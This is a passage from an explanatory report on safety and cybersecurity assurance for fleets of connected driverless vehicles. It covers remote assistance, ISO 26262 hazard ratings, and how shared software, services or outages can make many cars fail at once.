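# Cybersecurity assurance for fleets of connected autonomous vehicles

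## What a connected autonomous fleet is

A connected autonomous fleet is a group of driverless vehicles that one operator runs on shared software and services. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in cities in China, the United States and the Gulf; a smaller number of fleets haul freight. Each vehicle drives itself with its own sensors and computers, but it also exchanges data over mobile networks with the operator's servers (the "back end") and with staff who may be in another state or country. Cybersecurity assurance means producing evidence that nobody can use those connections, or the shared software, to cause unacceptable harm. The field draws on car engineering, computer security and aviation, where authorities have long approved one design and then monitored every aircraft built to it.

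### One trip

When a passenger in San Francisco requests a ride through the app of Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, the request goes to dispatch, the part of the back end that matches passengers with free cars. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, reports that operations centres also monitor each vehicle and the whole fleet, assist cars remotely, support riders and respond to incidents, and that all this typically needs two-way communication in near real time. For a moving car, that means a cellular link. The car and the back end continue to exchange data during the ride, because the passenger can change the pickup or drop-off point while it is under way, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's public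 utilities regulator.

From the kerb onward, the automated driving system (ADS) drives the car. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the level of this robotaxi, the system does all the driving, including bringing the car to a safe stop when it cannot continue, but only under stated conditions. A level 5 car would have no such conditions, but none is currently in prospect, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly survey of electric cars.

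Those stated conditions make up the operational design domain, which California's regulations describe as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate", with limits such as area, road type, speed and weather. Waymo's domain in California includes every type of road a ride-hailing service would use, all speed limits, all hours, rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the road. Our passenger's trip falls within this domain on almost any day in San Francisco. Waymo reserves the right to change the limits for some or all of its vehicles at any time, so they are not fixed in the car. The domain's outer boundary can also expand quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was making the whole addition within a week.

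The car also carries a street map far more detailed than a phone's. Before opening a service, Waymo makes these maps by sending out cars with human drivers aboard. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) describes this process for the company's planned launch in Madrid.

When a car's automated driving system (ADS) needs help interpreting a scene, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who answer its queries over the network without steering the car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that reaches a construction site with cones in an odd pattern. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the sensors have detected, can rewind the video, and confirms which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the agent may suggest a lane or propose a path, which the ADS checks against its sensor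 data and may reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, and a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad.

Suppose a fire then breaks out two streets ahead. The operations centre can send every car an avoidance area, a zone on the map that the cars must not enter. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can demand this, and a company must direct its fleet out of the zone within two minutes, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The rule is meant to let one instruction from outside the company change the behaviour of many cars at once.

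Some vehicles also receive short radio messages from other vehicles or from roadside equipment, such as a traffic signal that broadcasts when it will turn red. Engineers call this vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X. A robotaxi can operate without V2X, but one that uses it takes in data from equipment that its operator does not own or maintain.

After the passenger gets out, perhaps while charging, the car receives an over-the-air update, which is new software or a new map that the operator sends over a wireless link. Operators use these updates to correct and improve robotaxis already on the road, and the same release eventually reaches every car of the same type.

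### What the car needs from moment to moment

Operators say the car can steer and brake without any of these connections. In February 2026 Senator Markey's office sent seven American companies 14 questions about remote assistance, reasoning that a car with no safety driver needs much stricter safeguards than one with a human backup. Five of the seven (Aurora, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox) replied that a vehicle that loses the link, or gets no answer, can bring itself to a safe state. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, meaning the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. If no agent answers at the construction site and the ADS cannot interpret the cones, the car pulls over and waits. These are the companies' own accounts of their designs, and their letters include no test results.

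The car uses the other services at different rates. The cellular link runs throughout the trip because it carries monitoring, rider support and changes of destination. Dispatch is needed at the start and end of the trip and when the passenger changes plans. Remote assistance and avoidance areas are used occasionally, and on many trips not at all. Software and map updates arrive rarely, but the car uses its stored copies many times a second. The car detects a lost link at once and stops, but a flaw in an update stays in the car, and the ADS may not recognize it as a fault.

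Stopping can also cause problems. One car stopped at the side of the road is a nuisance, but a hundred stopped in live traffic lanes are more serious. In the spring of 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis halted in traffic in Wuhan after a system failure. Some months earlier, a power cut stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Singh mentions both incidents in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

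How much a remote worker can do to a car varies between operators. According to its letter to the senator, Tesla allows remote staff, as a last resort, to take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles per hour or less and drive it at up to 10. Specially trained Waymo agents can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though as of February 2026 nobody had done so outside training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and its Chinese competitor WeRide use true remote driving, but this is weaker evidence than a company's signed letter. Vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman objects to the terms used for this work. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls Waymo's assistants human drivers "in a very real sense", while granting that they are not full teleoperators.

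For security, what remote support is called matters less than which commands the car accepts, because anyone who steals a remote agent's login can send the same commands. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) similarly argues that neither staff nor outsiders can remotely steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks, because the trucks have no function for it. This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover an intruder who sends bad advice instead of steering commands. Protection against that depends entirely on the ADS's ability to reject the advice.

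### Safety, security and the ways of showing them

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a hazard is a state or behaviour of the vehicle that could lead to harm. At the construction site, the hazard is that the car mistakes the closed lane for the open one and drives towards the road workers. Security is protection against deliberate interference. Waymo, for example, encrypts all traffic between its cars and its support staff, and each end of the connection must prove its identity to the other. A threat is a deliberate act that could defeat such protection, such as using a stolen login to tell the car that the closed lane is open. The road workers would be in the same danger if the ADS misread a row of cones by accident, but an attacker can choose the moment and perhaps the number of cars.

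Assurance is justified confidence that a system has some property, and also the work of producing evidence for that confidence. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited the Waymo remote assistance programme that our passenger relied on. Its auditors spent several days at one of the programme's centres and compared Waymo's practice with the industry's own guidance. California has gone further and made the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are safe, part of its permits, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

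Certification is narrower. It is a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that a product or process meets a given standard. Tesla, whose cars carry passengers in Austin, holds a certificate under ISO 21434, the international standard for managing cybersecurity risk in road vehicles. The certificate covers the framework Tesla uses to design, build and maintain its cars, but does not establish that a particular car can withstand a particular attack.

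Vehicles reach the market through type approval or self-certification. Under type approval, a public authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the rules, and the authority steps in afterwards if it does not. The Jaguar that Waymo uses in San Francisco was self-certified for the American market, while the same model needed type approval in Europe. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members, as The Korea Herald noted in its report on the first UN rules for fully driverless vehicles, from June 2026. Both procedures were developed to assess the vehicle and did not cover dispatch servers, remote staff or emergency officials.

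### How large the fleets are

The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, most of them in China and the United States. The IEA cites estimates of between 700,000 and three million robotaxis in 2035, probably still concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. This range is a span of estimates, though news reports often call it the agency's forecast.

Fleets had grown further by late 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that Waymo grew from 3,000 cars in February to roughly 4,000 in October and aims for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September (DoNews, *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*), and its finance chief still expected 3,500 by the end of the year (Asianet Newsable, *Why Is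 PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*, 2026). Tesla had 1,302 vehicles on Texas's public register on 11 November, up from 739 a month before (Tesla Mag, *Robotaxi au Texas*, 2026). With the more than 1,000 cars that Baidu runs in Wuhan alone, these counts add up to about 9,000, more than the world total for 2025, even though they leave out several operators and many cities. The sum is rough because the dates differ and the Texas register lists vehicles that an operator may run without a driver, whether or not they are in service.

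Driverless trucks are fewer and newer than robotaxis. They began commercial work on American public roads in 2025, and Pony.ai plans to deploy 500 to 1,000 over two to three years (Ma, 2026, *Pony.ai's autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization*). California, which had barred driverless vehicles of more than about 10,000 pounds, lifted the ban in April 2026. Truck fleets have the same parts as robotaxi fleets, including remote assistants. Aurora's remote assistants are in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh.

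Individual driverless cars now have a fairly good safety record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to company figures reported by El Español. Those miles don't show what would happen if a flawed update, a wrong map or a stolen login reached 4,000 cars at once, since the record may contain no such day. Regulators have started to treat the fleet as a thing in its own right. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces a power to cap the size of a company's fleet and to restrict where, how fast and in what weather it may drive. A cap limits the damage, but officials still have to decide where to set it and when to lift it. To do that, they need to know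 what evidence would justify trusting the fleet, beyond trusting each car.

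## How safety is argued from components upward

Arguments about the safety of whole fleets start from the settled method engineers use to show that a single car is safe enough. The method comes from ISO 26262, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers the functional safety of mass-produced road vehicles, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in their electrical and electronic systems. The standard is not law in the United States or the European Union. However, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that a carmaker facing a defect claim can strengthen its defence by using compliance to show that it followed the industry's best practice.

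In a bottom-up safety argument, engineers infer a safety claim about the whole vehicle from evidence about its components. They first derive what each component must do from the requirements for the whole vehicle.

### Rating a brake failure

For example, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), a study for the American road safety regulator, applies the first phase of ISO 26262 to an ordinary hydraulic brake with antilock, traction and stability control.

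They first defined the "item", the function under study. It included the pedal, the hydraulics, the control module and its sensors, but not the steering or the accelerator. They then carried out a hazard analysis, listing the ways the item could put the car in danger. They found nine, including unintended braking and a complete loss of braking control. Engineers disregard the item's own safety mechanisms during this analysis, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), so a planned backup cannot lower a hazard's rating.

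The team then combined these hazards with 201 driving situations, which differ in speed, road surface, traffic and other conditions, and rated each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often a car is in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings determine how much effort engineers must put into preventing the brake from failing, though none of them measures how likely that failure is.

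If a driver brakes hard in heavy traffic at between 40 and 100 km/h and the brakes do not respond, someone could die (S3), and hardly anyone could avoid the crash (C3). Drivers often brake this way (E4). Together these ratings give ASIL D, the highest of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Schildbach's shortcut for the standard's table is to add the three digits. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower, or any zero among the three, requires only ordinary quality management (QM). If stability control fails during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at more than 100 km/h, the ratings are S3, E2 and C3, which add up to 8, or ASIL B. People could die in that crash too, but drivers seldom make the manoeuvre. Each hazard takes the highest level it reaches in any situation.

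These ratings depend on judgement. Two of the study's analysts could not agree whether a driver has a fair chance of controlling a car that accelerates by itself at high speed (C2) or almost none (C3). Kabir, Boddupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Automotive Functional Safety*, complain that the same product can be rated ASIL B in one analysis and ASIL C in another. The scales do leave room for opinion, though the standard limits the effect by basing ratings on the worst case.

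### Requirements down, evidence up

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, a requirement on the vehicle as a whole. For the brake, the most obvious goal is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking, which is rated ASIL D. Every requirement that engineers derive from a goal inherits its level, and a requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their levels. Becker and colleagues derived 198 requirements, 91 of them for the control module, 8 for the wheel speed sensors and 7 for the power supply. Many specify what a part must do when it detects a fault, and how soon. The usual time limit for reaching a safe state is about 150 to 250 milliseconds.

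Developing a part to ASIL D is expensive, but the standard lets engineers avoid some of the cost by splitting a requirement between two redundant channels, each able to meet it alone. It allows the split only if the channels are sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can then become two at B, or one at C and one at A, according to Mohan (2018), in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*. The brake study is a natural candidate because it requires a second means of braking in case the main one fails.

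The carmaker then passes the requirements to a supplier, which works out the technical details and builds the part. Under an agreement between the two firms, the supplier also provides its safety analyses, test results and audit reports. Kabir and colleagues note, however, that a supplier may develop an antilock system years before a particular carmaker becomes involved. The supplier then has to guess the requirements, and the carmaker later checks whether the guess fits.

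For hardware, the evidence is largely a failure rate, measured in "fit", or failures per billion hours. The standard's target is 10 fit for an ASIL D goal and 100 fit for B or C. If the manual for a ready-made controller lists 3 fit, an ASIL D function has 7 fit left for its sensors, valves and wiring. These targets cover random hardware faults, not deaths. A column in Communications of the ACM objects that the car industry avoids quantitative safety requirements, while aviation has long used a target of one failure in a billion flight hours.

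Software needs a different kind of evidence because it doesn't wear out, and the same error returns whenever the same conditions do. Engineers have to show that they specified, wrote and tested it with enough rigour, and the demands grow with the ASIL. For handling errors in ASIL C software, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, meaning that the software reduces its service instead of crashing. For ASIL D it adds independent parallel redundancy, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017).

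A fault tree combines the evidence by using OR and AND gates to connect the event that engineers want to prevent, at the top, to the failures that could cause it. Where any one failure is enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when they are small. Where several failures must happen together, engineers multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. *ALFRED* (2021) gives a small tree for a system with one controller, one battery and two sensors. Only one of the six ways to reach the top event requires two faults, with both sensors missing what they should detect. Each of the other five requires a single fault, including a missing battery and a battery with too little charge, so a third sensor would not help much.

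### When nobody can press the pedal

ISO 26262 counts the reactions of drivers, passengers and people nearby towards controllability, but in practice the driver matters most. A robotaxi has no driver, so Schildbach expects nearly every hazard to be rated C3, the least controllable class. Kabir and colleagues reproduce a hazard table for an electric car's motor controller, in which a failure during an evasive manoeuvre is rated ASIL A and a failure on an ordinary city road ASIL B. Both ratings assume a driver. Without one, the same calculation would raise them to B and C.

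Removing the driver hardly changes the ratings of the worst cases, which were already at C3. Loss of braking was ASIL D even with a driver at the wheel. But removing the driver also removes the safe state. For a serious fault in the control module, Becker and colleagues have the car switch off all the electronic brake functions, show a red light and leave the driver with the mechanical brake. In an empty robotaxi, nobody is there to use that brake. Schildbach finds the same assumption throughout the first edition of ISO 26262, which mostly treats a function as safe once it is off. A driverless car has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a minimal risk condition. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues applied the method to a driverless vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder, and also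 concluded that the lack of human supervision places exceptionally high demands on the system.

Exposure ratings are a problem for the manoeuvres that take a driverless car out of an emergency, because these are meant for rare events and rare events score low. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) reports that such manoeuvres are rated ASIL A or QM, and concludes that the levels alone cannot determine their safety goals. This seems right, since rare use is a good reason to give a low rating to a convenience feature but a poor one for a last resort.

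*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding two measures to the standard to supplement controllability. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do. "Transferability" is the car's ability to hand over to its fallback system in time and reach a minimal risk condition. It has four classes, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no usable fallback). Engineers would inject faults, record how often the car stops safely and compare the result with the class claimed for the design. A car designed to pull onto the shoulder may do worse on a road where parked lorries block the shoulder. If the result is two or more classes worse than claimed, the claim is invalid there unless the company changes the design or keeps the car off such roads. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a driverless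 truck company. The paper does not set pass marks, so for now the measures improve how evidence is reported but give regulators no way to judge how much is enough.

### Two brakes and one shared cause

Much of the argument depends on the word "independent", and a small calculation shows how much. Imagine a car with two braking channels, each of which fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. This is a poor figure, chosen to keep the sums simple. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

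10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

That is 10 fit, exactly the ASIL D target. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply. The shared part is

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶,

and the separate failures still contribute about 10⁻⁸. The total is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times worse than before and a hundred times over the target.

The usual remedies don't help much. A third channel would reduce the probability of all channels failing independently to about 10⁻¹², but if the shared cause disables all three, the total stays at 10⁻⁶. Making every channel ten times more reliable improves the result only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if failures were independent. To reduce the shared part to 10⁻⁸, engineers would have to cut the proportion of failures with a shared cause from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. They can't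 measure that proportion by testing each channel separately, however long they test.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because of one shared cause. In a cascading failure, one unit's fault brings down another. ISO 26262 groups both as dependent failures, meaning that their joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. It also prescribes a dependent-failure analysis, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes as a search for any single event or cause that could defeat a required independence and so violate a safety goal. The 2018 edition added guidance for this analysis. In the brake study, this means that a failure in one redundant element's power supply must not affect the other's, and the same applies to their communication paths.

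A search for common causes finds only those the engineers think of. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) presents a software tool that lets them enter a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine hitting several components, and recalculates the fault tree. The tool treats all faults they have not linked to a common cause as independent. If they overlook a common cause, the calculated failure probability therefore stays at 10⁻⁸, which is too low.

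The standard's second safeguard, freedom from interference, deals with software that shares a computer. Without it, a bug in a minor program could overwrite the brake program's memory or use up its processing time. Schildbach lists the protections: a memory protection unit that stops one program from writing into another's memory, a watchdog that checks that each task runs in order and on time, and end-to-end checks that reveal whether a message between computers has been corrupted. If the engineers can't show that these work, they must develop all the software on that computer to the highest level that any of it needs.

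Neither safeguard does much about a mistake that both channels contain from the start. Schildbach cites research in which independent teams wrote versions of the same program and made many of the same errors. If both channels run identical code, a bug in that code is a shared cause of failure in every case, not in 1% of cases.

### When everything works and the car is still wrong

The robotaxi in the previous section might mistake the construction site's closed lane for the open one even if every sensor and chip were working properly. ISO 26262 is of little help here because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are either omissions in the specification or sensors and algorithms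 that do not perform well enough. Kabir and colleagues give the example of a car whose sensors miss ice on the road, so it keeps its speed and skids.

Engineers working to this standard look for situations in which a system with no faults would still misjudge the road, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They can never identify all of these situations. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, observe that even a motorway, one of the simplest driving environments, will sometimes have a cyclist or pedestrian on it who should not be there. At level 4 the ADS, not a driver, must handle such surprises, including those that nobody tested.

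ISO 21448 does not apply to long-established functions such as stability control and airbags, so the brake in our example comes under ISO 26262 alone, while the ADS that operates it comes under both. ISO 21448 adds no new scale of risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) found that it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so it inherits the difficulties with exposure and controllability. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. False advice from an intruder is neither a fault nor an insufficiency under either standard. In October 2025, ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision.

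### The five premises

Put together, the argument for a conventional car rests on five premises, which the standards do not list in this form.

1. **Failures are random and have rates.** This holds reasonably well for chips and wiring. It has never held for software, which is why ISO 26262 relies on the rigour of development there. An attack has no failure rate either, and ISO/SAE 21434 deals with that risk.

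2. **Separate units fail independently.** Dependent-failure analysis and freedom from interference exist to check this. Engineers apply them mainly inside one vehicle, where they have split a requirement between channels or put several programs on one computer.

3. **The vehicle is the boundary of the analysis.** Becker and colleagues examined what happens if a braking request gets lost or corrupted on the car's internal network. They did not examine why another system might send a wrong request, since that system should have an analysis of its own. This is sensible as long as every such system is in the car. ISO 26262 applies to systems installed in vehicles, so an operator's dispatch server has no such analysis under it. The study does require the brake controller to prevent unauthorised access. If someone gets in anyway, the prescribed response is to switch off the electronics and leave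 the braking to the driver.

4. **Fleet risk is the sum of vehicle risks.** If 4,000 robotaxis each drive 4,000 hours a year, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour should occur somewhere in the fleet about once in six years. Piancastelli, Giusti and De Santis, in *Reliability-Driven Design Principles for Modern Automotive Systems*, point out that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly addresses how failure probabilities grow with the size of a fleet. The sum gives the right average even when the cars share causes of failure. It says nothing about how many cars will fail on the same day. Nor does the method prompt anyone to ask, because two robotaxis are not redundant channels of one system.

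5. **Evidence gathered before release stays valid.** Marko and colleagues note that the development of a conventional car was nearly finished once production was over, whereas makers of automated vehicles must keep changing cars already on the road. A correction in one function can disturb others that engineers have already proved, so the changed car needs new tests and perhaps a new certificate. The old evidence also ages faster when updates arrive by radio.

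## What networking does to the independence assumption

Three of the five premises concern how one unit relates to another: separate units fail independently, the vehicle is the boundary of the analysis, and fleet risk is the sum of vehicle risks. These hold fairly well for privately owned cars without a data link. Cars of the same model share a design, and carmakers sometimes recall a whole model year over one flaw, but that flaw causes failures in different cars on different days over several years. The cars in a robotaxi fleet also share live services and often the same software release, so a single flaw can reach all of them in the same minute.

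Failures can depend on each other in four ways, and ISO 26262 mainly covers dependencies within one vehicle, such as the shared power supply in the brake example. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that engineers can often address such common causes by technical means when they are hardware or software faults, but have more difficulty when working sensors detect their surroundings poorly. Using sensors based on different physical principles reduces this shared weakness but doesn't eliminate it.

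A common cause, such as an incorrect map that every car downloads, can also affect many cars at once. In a cascade, one car's failure causes the next, as when a car stops in a lane and the robotaxi behind it cannot get around it. Many cars can also do harm together even if none of them has failed. For example, robotaxis that each wait cautiously at a junction with dead traffic lights may together block an ambulance.

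A common cause of failure within one car raises that car's own failure rate, a hundredfold in the brake calculation, but one shared across cars can make their failures coincide without changing any car's rate. Engineers therefore cannot detect it from any figure they calculate for a single vehicle.

### Ten thousand cars and one shared service

Take a fleet of 10,000 cars that run round the clock. Suppose each car has a dangerous failure of its own at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is 100 fit, the target for an ASIL B or C goal. Multiplying the cars, the hours each one runs and the failure rate, as Piancastelli and colleagues do, gives

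10,000 × 8,760 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 9 failed cars a year.

If the failures are independent, two cars would fail on the same day about once in ten years, and in the same hour about once in 230 years.

Now suppose the cars also depend on a shared service that fails dangerously once in 1,000 years, on average, and takes every car with it. The same sum gives

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 failed cars a year.

| | Cars failing independently | Shared service failing |
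|---|---|---|
| Average failed cars per year | 9 | 10 |
| A typical year | 3 to 15 | none |
| Standard deviation, cars per year | 3 | 316 |
| Most cars failing in one hour over 1,000 years | 2 | 10,000 |

The averages are almost equal, and so are the rates for a single car. Once in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, close to the car's own 10⁻⁷. An engineer analysing one vehicle would add the two to get 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ and have no reason to treat them differently. The difference appears only when the analysis includes a second car. If failures were independent, one car's failure would not change the probability that the others had failed. In this fleet, when one car has just failed, there is a better than even chance that all the others have failed too.

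When failures are independent, the yearly total varies less relative to its size as the fleet grows, which is why insurers like to have many customers. Variation from shared causes doesn't average out this way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a result of this kind for fleets of software agents in finance that run on one AI model: a shock to the shared model has its full effect however many agents there are, while the independent part averages out. The mathematics depends only on what the units share, so it also applies to vehicles.

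Koopman uses insurance to make a similar point in *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024). A hurricane rarely hits any particular town, but one that does damages all the houses at once. An insurer that knows only its average loss can set a premium but can't tell how much money to hold for a year when one hits. Insurers therefore pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which spread it over many companies. Koopman calls the software equivalent a "cyber-hurricane" and asks how a car company could spread the loss from one in the same way.

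If only the average number of car failures matters, the shared service could be allowed to fail once in 1,000 years, which would make it cause about as many car failures as the cars' own faults do. That limit is too lenient if 10,000 cars failing together do more harm than 10,000 failing separately, for instance because there aren't enough tow trucks and ambulances. Officials would have to judge how much worse the joint failure is, because engineers can't calculate it. If they judged it ten times as bad, they would have to require that the service fail no more than once in 10,000 years.

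No one can show by observation that a service meets such a target, either. After ten years without a failure, an operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the service fails less than about once every three years. Claiming less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a failure. Ordinary computer services fall far short of the target. A server that is available 99.99% of the time is down for 53 minutes a year.

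Operators therefore have to assume that services will fail and design the cars to handle it. But every car runs the same fallback, so a flaw in it can make them all fail together. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, the service goes down once a year, and the fallback works 99.9% of the time. If the remaining 0.1% comes from unrelated faults in individual cars, each outage strands about ten cars. If instead each outage has a one in a thousand chance of triggering a flaw in the fallback software, all 10,000 cars fail together about once in 1,000 years. The average is ten cars a year in both cases. Testing one car a thousand times under the same conditions would not distinguish between them, but testing the fallback under many different kinds of outage might.

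### What can reach every car at once

Koopman wrote *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* in July 2024, just after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The paper lists nine examples of common causes in cars.

Four of the ways many cars can fail at once involve defects in their own software or hardware. A botched update can put the same software defect into every car, and so can an update to another company's component, as happened with CrowdStrike. A hardware design defect may go unnoticed until every car meets the same rare circumstance. As a precedent, Koopman cites the 1990s Intel processor that got certain divisions wrong. A known defect may also remain in old cars that nobody updates. For example, GPS satellites broadcast a week number that periodically returns to zero, which has repeatedly disrupted older receivers.

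In the back end, a central service may also go down, or a central database may become corrupted, for example when a cloud map takes in a bad update. The car would detect an outage at once, but it might not detect corrupted data.

Only one of the nine, a new attack or social media craze that works on every car from one maker, involves people who mean harm. Koopman mentions the videos that taught viewers to steal certain Kia cars. The independence assumption fails completely here, because a thief who learns the method can use it on every affected car.

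In the last two examples, no vehicle is faulty or under attack. In the first, a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, and a whole fleet of driverless cars can't handle the junctions. In the second, a wildfire surrounds a town whose residents have given up their own cars. The robotaxis are designed not to drive on a road with flames on both sides, and nobody can override them. This rule protects passengers who can leave another way, but these residents can't, so it puts the whole town in danger.

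Koopman's list is an expert's collection of examples and includes no rates. One of the failures it describes happened 17 months later, when a blackout left Waymo's cars standing at junctions in San Francisco. Koopman called it "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive.

### Outside the vehicle boundary

Several of these causes originate outside the scope of an ISO 26262 analysis. Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotaxi service as a system of systems with four levels. Level 0 is the whole service. Level 1 contains the vehicle, the back end, the depots and the ride-hailing platform. Level 2 contains the vehicle's subsystems, including the self-driving software, and level 3 contains functions such as steering, braking and lighting. The method of the previous section starts from the vehicle and works downwards, so it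 does not cover the back end, the depots or the ride-hailing platform.

Different companies often build and run those parts. Hamad and colleagues point to services that fit self-driving equipment to an existing car model, so the car and the equipment are developed and tested on separate schedules. Nobody is clearly responsible for the combination, which makes it hard to assess its risks or trace a security requirement from one company to the next. They warn that a breach in one subsystem can spread through the rest. Their paper surveys problems and doesn't measure how often this happens.

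Specialists in dependable computer systems have known about this gap for years. *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*, a white paper announcing a project by Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), observes that most published measures of dependability reflect thinking about cars with human drivers. It argues that safe operation goes beyond the single vehicle, so researchers must also study interactions among many vehicles and how errors might cascade. It then asks, "Could a common mode error or security flaw create gridlock or catastrophic failure?"

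The group still had no answer when it met in Kaunas, Lithuania, in May 2026. Esteves-Veríssimo (2026), in *Why are we still far from safe and secure autonomous vehicles?*, told the meeting that an analysis of the vehicle ecosystem as critical infrastructure was missing. Steiner (2026), in *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*, listed the effect of whole fleets becoming unavailable among the challenges for 2030 to 2040. He puts this later because nobody has yet sufficiently shown that single cars can drive themselves, even within limited domains, and he thinks that gap should close first. That order is fair for research, but operators haven't followed it. Steiner's slides include the stranded cars in San Francisco among recent incidents.

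### From one car to the next

So far, every car has failed from the same outside cause. In a cascade, failures spread from car to car. The branching ratio is the average number of further cars that each failed car causes to fail. If it is 0.5, one initial failure leads to two failed cars in all, on average. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. At 1 or more, the cascade may spread through a large part of the fleet. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* finds the same sharp threshold for its software agents. A fleet can therefore look stable for a long time while its ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and then become vulnerable to a much larger cascade after a small further increase.

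Remote assistance can raise the ratio. Waymo's 70 or so agents for 3,000 cars are enough when few cars need help at once. If all 3,000 requested help at the same time, and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait about 43 minutes. A waiting car might block a lane, and the robotaxi behind it might then request help too. Each request lengthens the wait for other cars, even though the agents, the network and the cars are all working normally.

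False information can spread as well. Some designs let cars share what their sensors detect, so that one can warn another of something round a corner. Encryption keeps outsiders from tampering with the messages, but Hamad and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a malicious car has valid credentials. The receiving car then has to check the message against another source, and there may not be one. Robotaxis that don't use such messages can't be misled this way, but they are limited to what their own sensors detect.

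### When the streets fail

If the cars only share a cause of failure, adding up each vehicle's risk still gives the right average harm. But if the harm depends on how many cars stop and where, even the average is wrong. For example, three cars stalled side by side close a three-lane street, while a single stalled car only slows traffic a little.

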